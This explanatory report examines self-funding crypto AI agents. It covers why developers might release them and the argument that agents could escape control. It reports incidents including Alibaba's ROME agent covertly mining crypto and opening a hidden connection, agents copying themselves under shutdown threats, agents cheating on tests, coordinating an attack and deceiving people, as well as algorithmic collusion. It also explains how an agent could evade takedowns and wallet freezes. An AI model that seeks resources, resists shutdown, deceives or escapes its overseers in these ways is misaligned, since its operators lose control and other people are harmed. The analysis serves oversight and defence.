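An agent might call for its own independence simply because its followers keep bringing the subject up. Users had found that they could make an agent repeat an insult by sending it often enough. Later, two agents with identical code, Adam and Eve, reacted differently when a developer proposed letting the public help design their offspring. Eve welcomed the idea, but Adam posted that it wanted "no human-interaction features" in its descendants. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the conversations stored in each agent's memory, not to any intention.

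### Why a developer might give up control

Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people with experience deploying such agents and analysed ten recorded talks. The main motive they found was to win the trust of people who buy an agent's token, who worry that its developer will sell the agent's holdings and disappear. One developer said the keys are "held by agents, not humans, so it won't be dumped". The interviewees had chosen to work on these agents, so they are likely to be more enthusiastic than most developers. But the motive makes commercial sense, because people may put more money into an agent if its developer can't take it.

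Buyers who fear theft need to know that the developer can't empty the agent's wallet. The developer can assure them of this by giving up the wallet's keys, while keeping the ability to stop the program. Spore.fun worked this way. A developer told Hu and colleagues that Spore.fun's servers would stop running any agent whose market value had been falling for two weeks. Hu and colleagues object that a kill switch defeats the purpose because it leaves a person in charge. Some buyers would also object, because a developer who can stop an agent can make its token worthless.

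Qu and colleagues argue that full independence could be profitable for developers too. Many threats to an agent's income come from platforms, which can suspend its account, limit its access or change their rules. An agent that didn't depend on any one platform would survive these actions and might earn more over time. But an agent can be independent of platforms without being independent of its developer, who could spread it across five hosting companies and keep the passwords to all five. Qu and colleagues expect the first self-copying agents to share a wallet with their developer, which suggests that developers who want money will keep some control.

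The other argument is stronger because it concerns people who aren't after money. Some may release an agent as an open-ended experiment, which Qu and colleagues compare to the beginnings of Bitcoin, the World Wide Web and the GNU free-software project. Bitcoin is the closest match because its anonymous creator disappeared and the network carried on, whereas the Web and GNU had well-known founders who stayed involved for decades.

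Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami (2024) openly state that they wanted to create artificial agents that live for themselves, "not as a tool for humans". In *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain*, they describe a system of self-copying contracts that they ran on an Ethereum test network in 2022. Coins there have no market value, so little was at stake, but they planned to move the system to the real network.

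Most developers would probably rather keep control of an agent that makes money, and may be legally liable for one that does harm. Their reluctance to give up control would make independent agents rare but might not prevent them. If 10,000 people were able to release a self-supporting agent and one in a thousand did, there would be ten such agents.

### What the projects of 2026 do in practice

Developers can already buy or download many of the parts. Marino and Juels describe a partnership between ElizaOS, a popular open-source framework for building agents, and Oasis, a blockchain network that uses TEEs. The partnership lets developers run agents on a decentralised network, where they can trade crypto and publish smart contracts. On Virtuals Protocol, another framework, people had launched more than 17,000 agents by September 2025, according to *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026).

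Few of these agents seem to be very independent. For the same paper, researchers interviewed core contributors to both frameworks, who agreed that genuinely autonomous execution is rare among the agents now in use. The researchers caution that the interviews are not a representative sample, but the contributors had reason to exaggerate their agents' independence, which makes the admission more credible. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a classification of projects that combine agents and blockchains, also puts agents that fund their own operations in one of the categories with the fewest projects. It calls these categories "opportunity-rich", so some developers may try to build such agents.

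Many existing agents also rely on services that other people control. A game developer told Hu and colleagues that most would collapse if somebody cut off their data feeds or their access to outside software. The Virtuals team said that successful agents tend to have publicly identified founders, so a developer who released an agent in secret might also find it harder to attract money.

An agent could also lose its operator through neglect. Hu and Fangting call agents that keep running after their owners die "feralized", but many more owners will lose interest in their agents than will die. A neglected agent would keep running only if it could already pay its own running costs.

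### The argument that an agent would escape

Allen and colleagues mention two ideas from AI safety research, imperfect rewards and instrumental convergence, when they explain how an unstoppable agent might do harm. The same ideas also support an argument that an agent might escape in the first place:

1. Training leaves the agent with goals that differ from what its developers intended.
2. Money, computing power and staying switched on would help it achieve almost any goal.
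3. The agent acts on this without being asked.
4. It has the skill and access to get beyond its developers' control.

The first premise is well supported, at least for small differences. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which software scores the agent's attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is only a substitute for what the developers want. An agent rewarded for passing a program's tests may learn to pass them without fixing the program. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, treats this as a routine hazard and describes four stages of checks to catch faulty tests and the flawed solutions they reward. But an agent that cheats on tests may have no tendency to seek money or avoid shutdown.

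The second premise, known as instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different goals tend to benefit from the same things. An agent that sells shoes and one that searches for new medicines would both do better with a bigger budget, and neither would achieve anything while switched off. Turner and colleagues (2021) proved a mathematical version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. In decision problems with certain symmetries, the best strategy for most possible goals is to keep many options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. However, the theorem is about perfect decision-makers, which today's models are not.

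The premise is also weaker for short tasks. The importer's agent needed two cents and a few seconds to buy a forecast, and switching it off an hour later would not have made the forecast worse. An agent with an open-ended goal, such as earning as much as possible, has far more use for money and time. People set such goals for agents they want to be self-supporting, so the argument for escape applies best to agents that somebody has already designed to persist.

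The third premise is the most disputed. Developers train models to follow instructions and can train them to accept being switched off, so a model might be able to identify money as useful and still not try to get it. But an agent might misbehave without a secret plan, by repeating an unwanted action that had earned high scores in training. The fourth premise depends on hacking and copying skills, which have improved quickly.

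### The Alibaba mining incident

*Let It Flow* describes an incident that happened while the Alibaba-linked team was training an agent called ROME. Axios drew attention to it in March 2026 with *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious activity from the training servers. Some of it was attempts to reach the company's internal network, and some resembled cryptocurrency mining, in which computers do calculations for a blockchain in return for new coins. The team first suspected an outside attacker or a configuration error, but the alerts recurred over several training runs. They coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the commands responsible. It had used graphics processors meant for training to mine crypto, and had once opened a hidden connection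 to an outside computer. It hadn't been prompted to do either, and its tasks didn't require them.

The timing and the logs are good evidence that the agent's commands caused the activity, but why it issued them is less clear. The team calls the events "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, but an action is instrumental only if it serves some goal, and the team also says that the tasks didn't require mining. Mining would be a clearer case of resource-seeking if the agent had tried to spend the coins. The team's account doesn't mention any attempt to do so, the amount mined or the address that would have received it. The agent might instead have been imitating mining instructions in its training data, or running somebody else's software with a miner hidden inside.

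The agent connected to an outside computer, but the team doesn't report that it copied itself or left Alibaba's servers, so Axios's headline that the agent "freed itself" is misleading. The agent still had operators, who learned what it was doing because a firewall outside its control alerted them.

The team responded mainly by changing the agent's training. They sorted the unsafe behaviour into problems of security, control and trustworthiness, then built practice tasks in which an agent could behave unsafely in similar ways. In one, an agent editing code could take a short cut by altering protected system files. The team also prepared examples of agents completing such tasks safely, for further training. Axios adds that they tightened the restrictions on the model. The team's account of the incident gives no figures for how well the changes worked.

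### Copying under pressure and the sandbox incidents

Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested more directly whether agents copy themselves without being told to. They gave agents based on 21 models realistic jobs, such as keeping a service running as demand changed, and put them under pressure, for example by threatening to shut them down. They measured how often the agents made more copies of themselves than the job needed, and how many extra copies they made. Over half the models scored above the researchers' threshold for concern.

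This is better evidence of a tendency to copy than the experiments in which people ordered agents to spread. But making too many copies while managing a service is different from escaping. The agent may have misjudged how many the job needs, and the operator could still delete the extras.

Agents got out of their test environments in 2026. Glyn Moody counts three major incidents in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026). In one, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately found a way to communicate, and 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, the website for open-weight models. In another, OpenAI agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board. In the third, during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent invented false identities to deceive real people.

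These incidents show that an agent can get past its restrictions without anyone telling it to. They are weaker evidence that agents seek money or survival. In the Hugging Face incident the agents were looking for a way to cheat on a security test, and on the wiki they were helping one another solve tasks. Both cases fit imperfect rewards better than instrumental convergence.

Moody argues that "rogue" is an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines but hides the important issues. The word suggests an agent that has turned against its makers, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to score better on a test they had been given. Developers who expect a rebellion might overlook flaws in their own tests. "Rogue" can also mean outside authorised control, which is accurate here. But Axios wrote that ROME "went rogue and started a side hustle", and most readers would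 take that to mean the agent had ambitions of its own.

### Which route is more likely

An agent released deliberately looks more likely to last than one that escapes, mainly because a person can do the hardest parts in advance. They can choose an open-weight model, fund the agent's wallet, open accounts in their own name and tell the agent to keep itself running. An escaped agent would have to arrange all this itself before anyone noticed. If it used a closed model, the company running that model could also cut off its access.

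No escaped agent is publicly known to have set itself up this way. That is only mildly reassuring, because companies don't always report incidents promptly. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki incident for many months before it became public.

The two routes could also combine, even if the developer did not mean to release the agent and the agent did not have independence as a goal. Someone might give an agent a wallet, broad permissions and an instruction to make as much money as it can, while intending to keep control. If the agent then copied itself to earn more, its owner might discover the copies too late to stop them.

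## What could shut such an agent down

An owner who finds stray copies of an agent late may still be able to remove them all if new ones appear slowly enough. The warning's fifth premise is that the copies spread faster than anyone removes them. Nobody has measured either rate for a real agent, but arithmetic can show which rates would matter, and several large crypto thefts in 2026 show how fast some of the companies involved can act.

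### The race between copying and takedown

Qu and colleagues express the premise as a condition for an agent to persist:

> rate of new copies > rate of takedowns

Suppose each copy makes another every 10 days on average and survives for 15 days. It then makes 1.5 copies in its lifetime, so the condition holds. The agent could still die out if somebody takes down the first copy before it makes any others.

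Mathematicians call this a birth-and-death process. In the simplest version, a copy has the same chance of copying itself every day, the same chance of going down every day, and no effect on the fate of the others. With the figures above, the first thing to happen to a copy is that it makes another 60% of the time and that somebody takes it down 40% of the time. Let *q* be the probability that one copy's line eventually dies out. If the takedown comes first, the line has ended. If the new copy comes first, there are two lines, and both must die out, which has probability *q* × *q*. Therefore:

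> *q* = 0.4 + 0.6*q*²

The solutions are 1 and 2/3, and the smaller one applies when copying outpaces takedowns. One copy's line therefore dies out with probability 2/3, or about 67%, which equals 10 days divided by 15 days. The lines of ten independent copies all die out with probability (2/3)¹⁰, or about 2%.

If copying still takes 10 days but copies survive only 8, each makes 0.8 further copies on average, and the agent always dies out eventually. The table shows how much a few days' difference in survival matters when the copying time stays the same.

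| Average survival of a copy | Average number of copies | Chance that one copy's line dies out | Chance that ten copies' lines all die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 days | Halves every 28 days | 100% | 100% |
| 12 days | Doubles every 42 days | 83% | 16% |
| 15 days | Doubles every 21 days | 67% | 2% |
| 30 days | Doubles every 10 days | 33% | 0.002% |

An agent is much easier to stop while it has only one or two copies. Even when takedowns outpace copying, removing a large number of copies takes a long time. If an agent already had 1,000 copies and each survived 8 days on average, the last would typically disappear after seven or eight months.

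Real rates would vary with how the agent spreads. The blogging agent with $32 a week to spare needed more than five weeks to pay for a copy's first week, so its copies would have to survive longer than that on average. Palisade's agent made three copies in under three hours, but on machines the researchers had prepared. An agent that breaks into machines would slow down as it ran out of easy targets. Defenders would also get faster as they learned to recognise it, though an agent that could change its tactics might undo some of their progress.

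### When many copies fail together

The calculation assumes that each copy goes down separately. But copies of one agent are likely to share a lot, such as a model company, a hosting company or a wallet, and whoever controls something they all need can remove them all at once.

Suppose ten copies all use the same company's model, and each day there is a 1% chance that the company notices them and cuts them all off. The chance that any of them lasts a year is below 3%, and it would be no higher with ten thousand copies. By contrast, ten copies had a 98% chance of never dying out when takedowns were independent and each copy survived 15 days.

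A sweep that misses a few copies achieves much less. If a hosting company removed 90 copies out of 100, the line would again have a 98% chance of surviving through the other ten. At the rates in the first example, it would grow back to 100 copies in about ten weeks on average. Defenders would have to catch nearly all the copies at once or repeat the sweep every few weeks.

A developer who wants an agent to last would therefore spread it across several companies. That makes the agent more complicated to run, and it doesn't protect the agent if the companies share information about it.

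### Model companies and hosting companies

A model company can cancel an account almost immediately once it knows which customer to cut off. Finding the customer is likely to take longer, because an agent's requests may look like anyone else's. The agent might also buy access to the model through an intermediary, in which case the model company might need the intermediary's help to find it. Qu and colleagues name two such services that accept crypto, OpenRouter and AI/ML API.

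Losing one model need not be fatal, since an agent's harness could switch to another company's or to an open-weight model of its own.

Hosting companies have more direct control because they can switch off a copy whichever model it uses, but they also have to spot it first. Qu and colleagues suggest monitoring for unusual patterns of automated buying. For example, an account might rent a server, copy its files there and soon rent another. A growing business might do the same, so a company that reacted to every instance would cut off legitimate customers.

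An agent could survive being shut down by one hosting company if it used several, and it could avoid relying on them at all by hijacking other people's machines. The owners could still switch those machines off, but each would have to notice the problem first, and the owner of an infected TV box might never notice.

A third option is a decentralised network that sells computing time. Allen and colleagues think such networks are poorly suited to training very large models because the connections between the machines are slow. They expect the networks to be cheaper than ordinary cloud companies for small jobs, including running an existing model, though they say direct cost comparisons are lacking. An agent trying to survive needs to run a model, not train one, so these networks may suit it well, and they are also the hardest source of computing to police.

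### How stablecoin issuers freeze money

An agent that pays for its computing needs access to its money as well as to machines. Allen and colleagues report that x402 and similar payment systems run "overwhelmingly" on stablecoins, the easiest form of crypto to freeze.

The program behind a stablecoin such as USDC keeps a list of blocked addresses alongside its table of balances. Circle, which issues USDC, can freeze an agent's money by adding the agent's address to the list. The agent still has its private key and its balance, but the program rejects any payment the agent signs. Tether, which issues the stablecoin USDT, has a similar list and can also destroy frozen tokens and issue replacements to their rightful owner.

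Tether and Circle both froze stolen funds quickly on 29 October 2026, when North Korean hackers took more than $6 billion from Binance, the largest crypto exchange. Weeks and Kharif (2026), in *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto*, report that Tether froze more than $1.5 billion in 30 minutes and that Circle froze $1.1 billion. Reuters' *Tether, Circle freeze $2.38 billion after Binance reports security incident* (2026) reported a slightly lower total that day. The two companies' main stablecoins make up 86% of all stablecoins in circulation, so an agent that uses stablecoins probably uses one of theirs.

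The freezes still left 56% of the stolen money out of reach, according to an estimate by the analytics firm Elliptic cited in Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026), an AI-written summary of another outlet's report. That money included 18,270 bitcoin, which no issuer can freeze.

A month earlier, hackers had stolen an estimated $351.6 million from another exchange, Bitget. Circle and Tether blocked the thieves' wallets within a day, but this froze only $318,000, or less than 0.1%, according to 채 (2026), in *서클·테더, 빗겟 해킹 자금 3억5160만달러 중 31만8000달러만 동결 그쳤다*. Most of the rest was already in ether. After thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025, the FBI reported within days, in the public notice *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), that they had already turned some of it into bitcoin and other assets and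 spread it over thousands of addresses. A program can make such swaps at any hour, so an agent could probably do the same.

A small agent might never attract an issuer's attention. Tether blocked 4,858 addresses holding $2.24 billion in 12 months, according to *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a guide by the law firm EMM Legal. Those addresses held about $461,000 on average, while the blogging agent earned $200 a week. Many held less than the average, but investigators have little reason to pursue a few hundred dollars unless the agent is doing serious harm.

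Issuers also act mostly on request. Tether says it works with more than 340 law enforcement agencies in 65 countries. Its joint unit with the blockchain network TRON and the analytics firm TRM Labs has frozen assets within 24 hours in emergencies, Unchained reports. But until recently, Circle usually waited for a court order, so a thief could move the money before a judge ruled. In April 2026, critics blamed Circle for not freezing money from a $285 million theft at the trading platform Drift, according to Fortune (2026).

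Tether has been inconsistent too. ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, reports that a wallet belonging to Huione, a Cambodian financial group, sent at least $1.4 billion in USDT after US authorities called the group a money launderer. If a wallet that prominent could keep operating for months, an agent's wallet could too.

Giving each copy its own wallet protects an agent less than it seems to. On 9 November 2026 Tether blocked five addresses, which held about $24 million, in a single batch of transactions added to Ethereum's record, according to EconoTimes' *Tether Blocks Five Ethereum Addresses Holding 24.35 Million USDT* (2026). An issuer could do the same to the wallets of an agent's copies if it knew their addresses. When an agent sends a new copy its first week's money, the payment links their wallets on the public record, unless the agent hides the connection.

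An agent can keep working after its wallet is frozen. If it has paid for its server until the end of the month, it can run until then. It can also create a new wallet and ask its customers to pay there. A freeze therefore only takes the agent's savings, so an agent that spends its money as it comes in has little to lose. An agent could also keep its savings in bitcoin or in a decentralised stablecoin such as DAI, which no single company issues.

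### Exchanges and the blockchains themselves

Exchanges can hold an agent's money when the agent swaps crypto for dollars, or one kind of crypto for another. Marino and Juels describe these on-ramps and off-ramps, along with the companies that hold customers' private keys, as some of the few places where anyone can exert control. An exchange that has checked a customer's identity can also help investigators find the person behind an account.

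An agent could avoid these checks by choosing an exchange that enforces them poorly or operates in a country without such rules. It could also swap tokens through a smart contract, with no company involved.

The people who run a blockchain are the last resort. Reversing transactions on Ethereum itself, as the community did after the attack on The DAO, takes broad agreement and has happened very rarely. But many people now use layer-2 networks, which process transactions more cheaply and then record the results on Ethereum. Some of these networks have a small committee with emergency powers.

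Arbitrum, one such network, has a 12-member Security Council. In April 2026 an attacker stole about $292 million from the crypto project Kelp DAO and moved part of it to Arbitrum. The council seized 30,766 ether there, worth about $71 million, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). Global Ledger, an analytics company, found that the thief made the first transfer less than two minutes after the theft and the last within two hours, whereas the council acted two days later. The council could still seize the ether because the thief had left it on Arbitrum. Another 75,700 ether, worth about $175 million, was on Ethereum itself, where the council could not seize it.

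The council stepped in again after the Binance theft. Basis Desk reports that nine council members approved a temporary change to the software that passes transactions into Arbitrum, which let them move 8,425 ether out of the hackers' address without its private key. Most other layer-2 networks could also change their rules without giving users time to leave. According to the same report, 79 of the 83 networks that the monitoring site L2BEAT tracks have no delay before an upgrade takes effect.

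These cases show that money on a blockchain is sometimes subject to outside control. They also suggest that committees will use such powers mainly for very large thefts. A nine-person committee is unlikely to hold an emergency vote over an agent with a few hundred dollars. The agent could also avoid the risk by keeping its money in bitcoin or on Ethereum itself.

### Limits that an owner can set in advance

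All these companies and committees act after an agent has begun causing trouble. An owner can also restrict an agent before giving it any money. Allen and colleagues argue that a blockchain needs such limits more than an ordinary platform does, because there may be no operator who can suspend a misbehaving agent or reverse its payments. They think reputation scores are not enough, since an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done harm.

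The importer's agent shows how the main safeguards would work:

- **Spending cap.** The importer limits the agent to $1 a day. If somebody hijacked it, they would need 20 days to take the whole $20.
- **Rate limit.** The agent can make at most ten payments an hour, which slows down a fault that makes it buy the same forecast repeatedly.
- **Circuit breaker.** If the agent suddenly spends a week's usual amount in an hour, the wallet suspends its permission to pay. Stock exchanges similarly halt trading when prices move too sharply.
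- **Several signatures.** A payment above $5 needs two of three private keys. The agent holds one, and the importer and his business partner hold the others.
- **Human approval.** The importer confirms an unusual payment with a fingerprint or face scan on his phone.

Allen and colleagues propose the first three, while Marino and Juels suggest spending limits, multiple signatures and human approval. Each has a drawback. A cap that is too low prevents the agent from buying an urgent forecast, and a circuit breaker that is too sensitive will stop the agent during a busy but harmless night. A thief who knows the threshold can stay just below it. Marino and Juels also warn that an agent might deceive people into approving payments without proper thought, which may not take much deception if the importer has already approved a hundred harmless ones.

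An agent that can edit its own files might remove a limit that its owner puts only in the harness. If a smart contract holds the money and enforces the limit instead, the agent can't get around it by changing its own code.

Marino and Juels suggest off switches for smart contracts that agents create. Each contract would include a stop command that only the holder of a particular key could use. This could have ended the pyramid scheme in their example, provided the operator rather than the agent held the key. But stopping the contract would leave the agent running. They also propose research on reversible payments, which would give victims some time to get their money back but would make sellers wait to be sure a payment was final.

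For agents whose owners haven't set such limits, Marino and Juels propose monitoring. Exchanges and wallet companies could watch agents' known addresses and search for patterns that suggest a program is making the payments. Many ordinary trading programs also make automatic payments, so such a pattern would be a reason to examine an address more closely but wouldn't be enough to conclude that it belongs to a dangerous agent.

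### An agent released in bad faith

Most of these safeguards work only if the owner cooperates. Someone who wants an agent to survive shutdown would leave out the spending cap and the circuit breaker, and would not give anyone else a key. Limits set in good faith could also fail if the agent escaped. A cap on the importer's wallet would still protect his $20, but a copy of the agent that created its own wallet and earned its own money would have no cap.

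Allen and colleagues propose caps and circuit breakers for ordinary agents. These measures don't answer C-2.8, their open research question about shutting down unstoppable agents. Even for ordinary agents, they ask which kinds of safe behaviour a blockchain could enforce.

Other people could impose limits without the owner's consent. Qu and colleagues suggest obstructing fully automated customers, for example with puzzles meant to tell people from programs, or by requiring a human to take part in sensitive transactions. This might slow an agent down, and models struggled with identity checks in the 2025 replication tests. But x402's main attraction is that a program can pay without opening an account, so sellers who adopted it would be reluctant to add the obstacles back. The checks would also hinder the importer's agent, which is harmless.

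A more selective approach would be to ask for proof that an agent has safeguards. Allen and colleagues describe a technique in which a language model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) inspects an agent's private code and scores it. The hardware then signs evidence that links the score to that exact code. A hosting company could require a good score before renting out a server, without the developer having to publish the code. The survey presents this as a way to build trust between agents, but it could also keep out agents built without the usual limits.

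That would work only if most sellers demanded a score, since an agent needs just a few who don't. Allen and colleagues also ask whether such audits would reliably catch a flaw hidden in code written to pass them. Marino and Juels propose testing agents before release for their ability and tendency to misuse crypto, which could help responsible companies, but a criminal could skip the tests.

Shutting down an agent released in bad faith therefore depends on outsiders finding it and cutting off something it needs. They have several chances to do this if the agent rents servers and pays in stablecoins, because it leaves a trail of payments and relies on companies that can refuse its business. An agent that runs an open-weight model on hijacked machines and needs no money is harder to shut down. Freezing wallets would not stop it, so the owners of the infected machines and the security specialists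 who already fight botnets would have to.

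## How such agents could affect crypto markets

Even agents that are easy to shut down could disturb a market. A thousand ordinary trading agents, each with an owner who could switch it off, might move prices more in an hour than one agent that has escaped its owner's control and has $200 to spend. The claim that agents could destabilise crypto markets covers several dangers. Agents might stop competing with one another, or run investment funds that lose money to outsiders or insiders, but these would mostly shift money from some traders to others. A crash is more likely to come from many agents making the same mistake, or perhaps from a sudden rush of buying that then reverses.

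### Traders that learn not to compete

Suppose two traders both know that a token is worth $12 more than its current price. Each unit they buy raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price.

| Units bought by A and B | Price rise | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | $6 | $18 | $18 |
| 4 and 3 | $7 | $20 | $15 |
| 4 and 4 | $8 | $16 | $16 |

Whether B buys three units or four, A earns more by buying four, and the same is true for B. If they compete, both buy four and make $16 each. If both held back and bought three, they would make $18 each, but the price would end up $6 below the token's true value instead of $4.

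*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested whether trading programs would learn to limit their trading without agreeing to do so. In its simulated market, two informed traders know the value of a new asset in each round. Other traders buy and sell at random, and some investors ignore the news and buy more when the price is low. A market maker, a dealer who takes the other side of everyone's trades, sets the price.

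The informed traders are simple learning programs. Each keeps a table with a score for every order size in every situation, where a situation consists of the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value. After each trade, the program updates one score:

> new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best score in the next situation)

The programs choose order sizes at random at first, but increasingly choose the size with the highest score. They can't communicate, and nobody tells them they have a rival. Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times, continuing each run until neither program had changed its strategy for a million rounds. The programs consistently ended up with profits above the competitive level, though below what a perfect cartel would earn.

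The programs came to collude in one of two ways, depending on the market. When there was little random trading and many investors ignored the news, the last price was a good sign of whether both programs had placed small orders. The programs learned that small orders earned the most after a moderate price change, and because both then placed them, the next change was usually moderate too. After a sharp change, both went back to large orders for a while and earned less. This works like a punishment for breaking an agreement, although it isn't planned. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

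In other markets, the programs colluded through what the paper calls "artificial stupidity". If a program places a large buy order just as random traders happen to buy, it takes a heavy loss. It then gives large orders a very low score and stops trying them, so the score is never corrected. After a lucky profit, the program repeats the trade, and the later results correct the score sooner. Both programs therefore drift towards small orders, and each profits because the other trades too cautiously.

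In both kinds of market, more collusion meant less liquidity and less accurate prices, which is bad for other traders. Lower liquidity could also make a crash worse, because a large order would move the price further.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that traders can't collude without an agreement or do wrong without intent. This dispute is mainly about the definition of collusion, since other traders lose money whether or not the behavior is called that. Dou and colleagues define collusion by its results and accept that the "stupidity" version might not count under a stricter definition.

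It is less clear whether the result applies to AI agents. The simulated programs needed at least 20 million rounds to settle, in a market whose rules never changed. An agent built on a language model would have far less practice, though it might work out from general knowledge that holding back is profitable. Collusion also weakened as the number of informed traders grew, and a popular token has many. The IC3 survey cites the paper as showing that profit-seeking AI agents can collude, but this is unproven for agents built on language models.

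A senior official at the US Justice Department warned of autonomous algorithmic collusion in 2025, according to a law firm's article listed in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026). But Dou and colleagues point out that competition authorities usually look for communication or shared intent, which these programs lack. They add that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has approved a type of order on the Nasdaq stock exchange that uses the same general kind of learning.

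### The CoinAlg Bind

Some agents invest a community's pooled money. *The CoinAlg Bind* (Fábrega, Austgen and colleagues, 2026) calls such a shared investment program a collective investment algorithm, or CoinAlg. The paper argues that a CoinAlg will lose money to outsiders if its strategy is public and may lose money to insiders if the strategy is secret.

Suppose a fund's program predicts that a token will rise from $10 today to $15 tomorrow, and the fund decides to buy 500. Every 100 tokens bought raise the price by 20 cents, and every 100 sold lower it by the same amount. A trader pays or receives, per token, the average of the prices before and after the trade. If nobody interferes, the fund pushes the price up to $11 and pays $5,250. The tokens are worth $7,500 the next day, so it makes $2,250.

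If the program is public, an outsider can run a copy and see the order coming:

1. The outsider buys 500 tokens for $5,250, which raises the price to $11.
2. The fund buys its 500 for $5,750, which raises the price to $12.
3. The outsider immediately sells 500 for $5,750.

The outsider makes $500, and the fund's profit falls by the same amount, to $1,750. Traders call this a sandwich attack. It works even if the prediction is wrong, because the outsider has sold before anyone finds out. An outsider who trusts the prediction could instead keep the tokens and make $2,250 the next day.

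Keeping the program secret prevents outsiders from doing this, but the developer or the company that hosts the program can still see the order. Either could make the same $500, and the investors might never know.

The fund could cancel its order whenever somebody else buys first. Fábrega and colleagues show that this works if the two sides meet only once. If they meet repeatedly, the outsider can threaten to block all the fund's trades by buying ahead of every future order. Carrying out the threat would cost the outsider money, so the fund might not believe it. But if the outsider has already committed to it, for instance through a smart contract, the fund earns more by giving up a share of its profit.

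The researchers also used just over a year of price data from Uniswap, an exchange that runs as smart contracts on Ethereum, to simulate a fund that could predict prices perfectly. In one run, the fund's strategy was public, and sandwich attacks cut its profit by 27.6%. In another, the strategy was secret, but an insider leaked whether the next order would be to buy or to sell about two minutes in advance, which cost the fund 17.8% of its profit. A real fund's losses could differ, since no real fund has perfect foresight. Small orders in a busy market were safe from attack because the trading fees would have exceeded the attacker's gains.

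Fábrega and colleagues propose a partial remedy called a "randomising wrapper". A secret program lists acceptable trades, and a public program picks one at random. Both run inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), so even the developer shouldn't know the choice in advance. If the fund bought its 500 tokens at a random time during the day, an attacker would have to buy early and risk the price falling while waiting.

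Random timing alone may not protect a fund whose strategy is public. In another set of simulations, such a fund traded at secret, random times, about twice a day on average, and an attacker who guessed the next time still made a substantial profit on average. Choosing the token or the amount at random would hide more, but the fund would sometimes make worse trades. The wrapper also offers no protection if an insider can break into the hardware.

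Another proposal is to pay a reward to anyone who correctly predicts enough of a fund's trades to prove that it is leaking. Under the strict standard of proof the paper gives as an example, this would take at least 128 correct buy-or-sell predictions, or over two months at two trades a day.

The bind mostly threatens a fund's investors rather than the market as a whole. It could also threaten an agent that trades to pay for its own computing. If the agent ran on an open-weight model with published code, other traders could run copies of it and take part of its income.

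### Many agents making the same mistake

Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance on any given day of wrongly selling all their tokens. If their mistakes are independent, about ten agents sell on a typical day, with little effect on the market. If the mistakes come from one fault that affects all the agents simultaneously, none sell on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 sell at once on the other day. The average number of mistakes is the same, but only the shared fault could cause a crash. The falling price might then lead agents without the fault to sell too.

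Agents could share a fault because they use the same model, or because different models learned similar habits in training. The Bitcoin Policy Institute found a preference for saving in Bitcoin among leading models, which may be one such habit. Collusion can have the same cause as correlated mistakes. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, attributes the "stupidity" route to collusion to "homogenized learning biases", meaning that the programs misjudge the market in the same way.

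The best evidence from real trading suggests that the software around the models also matters. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) studied two groups of agents that traded real money. In the first, 3,505 agent-run accounts traded memecoins, tokens whose prices depend mainly on jokes and publicity, for 21 days in February and March. In the second, people created between 500 and 599 agents to bet on crypto prices from June to August, with about 100 active at a time.

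The settings and lists that the platform presented to the agents affected their behaviour more than their users' written strategies did. Ranking just inside a leaderboard's top three, rather than just outside, made an option about 1.75 times as likely to attract agents. A platform that changed its leaderboard could therefore send many agents towards the same token, even if they ran on different models. However, lasting differences between individual agents accounted for 60% of the variation in the researchers' analysis.

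Small tokens are the most exposed. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* reports that the largest holdings of every agent project in its detailed comparison included at least one token with a total market value below $10 million. In markets that small, agents can move prices with their own trades. The man who received Lobstar Wilde's tokens sold them for less than a tenth of their supposed value. A few hundred agents selling together could ruin a token like that without visibly affecting bitcoin.

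A shared fault would do more damage if the agents were also hard to shut down. Agents without owners would keep selling even after the problem became obvious, when the owner of an ordinary agent could switch it off. But they could sell only what they held, so the damage would depend on the size of their holdings.

### A rush to buy computing power or tokens

A cheaper model or a profitable new kind of work could prompt thousands of agents that pay for their own computing to rent more servers at once. Some might first have to buy a particular crypto token to pay for the servers. The token's price would jump, then fall once the agents had what they needed.

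How such agents could affect crypto markets is conjecture. The IC3 survey's passage on unstoppable agents doesn't describe any effect, and neither Dou and colleagues nor Fábrega and colleagues model one. If 10,000 agents each spent $168 a week, the cost of running MiniMax's model continuously, together they would spend $1.68 million a week. That could move the price of a token with a total value of $10 million, but it would make little difference to the price of a major cryptocurrency. It would have almost no effect on the price of a stablecoin, because the issuer can create more when demand rises.

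### How much trading agents do

Estimates of agents' share of the market vary widely because they count different things. *Will Agents take over DeFi?* (2026), by the crypto investment firm DWF Labs, attributes 19% of all blockchain activity to agents. It also says that full autonomy remains "unrealized" and that people still trade better than agents. A share of activity may be a poor measure of how much money agents move, since a two-cent payment for a weather forecast and a million-dollar trade can each count as one transaction.

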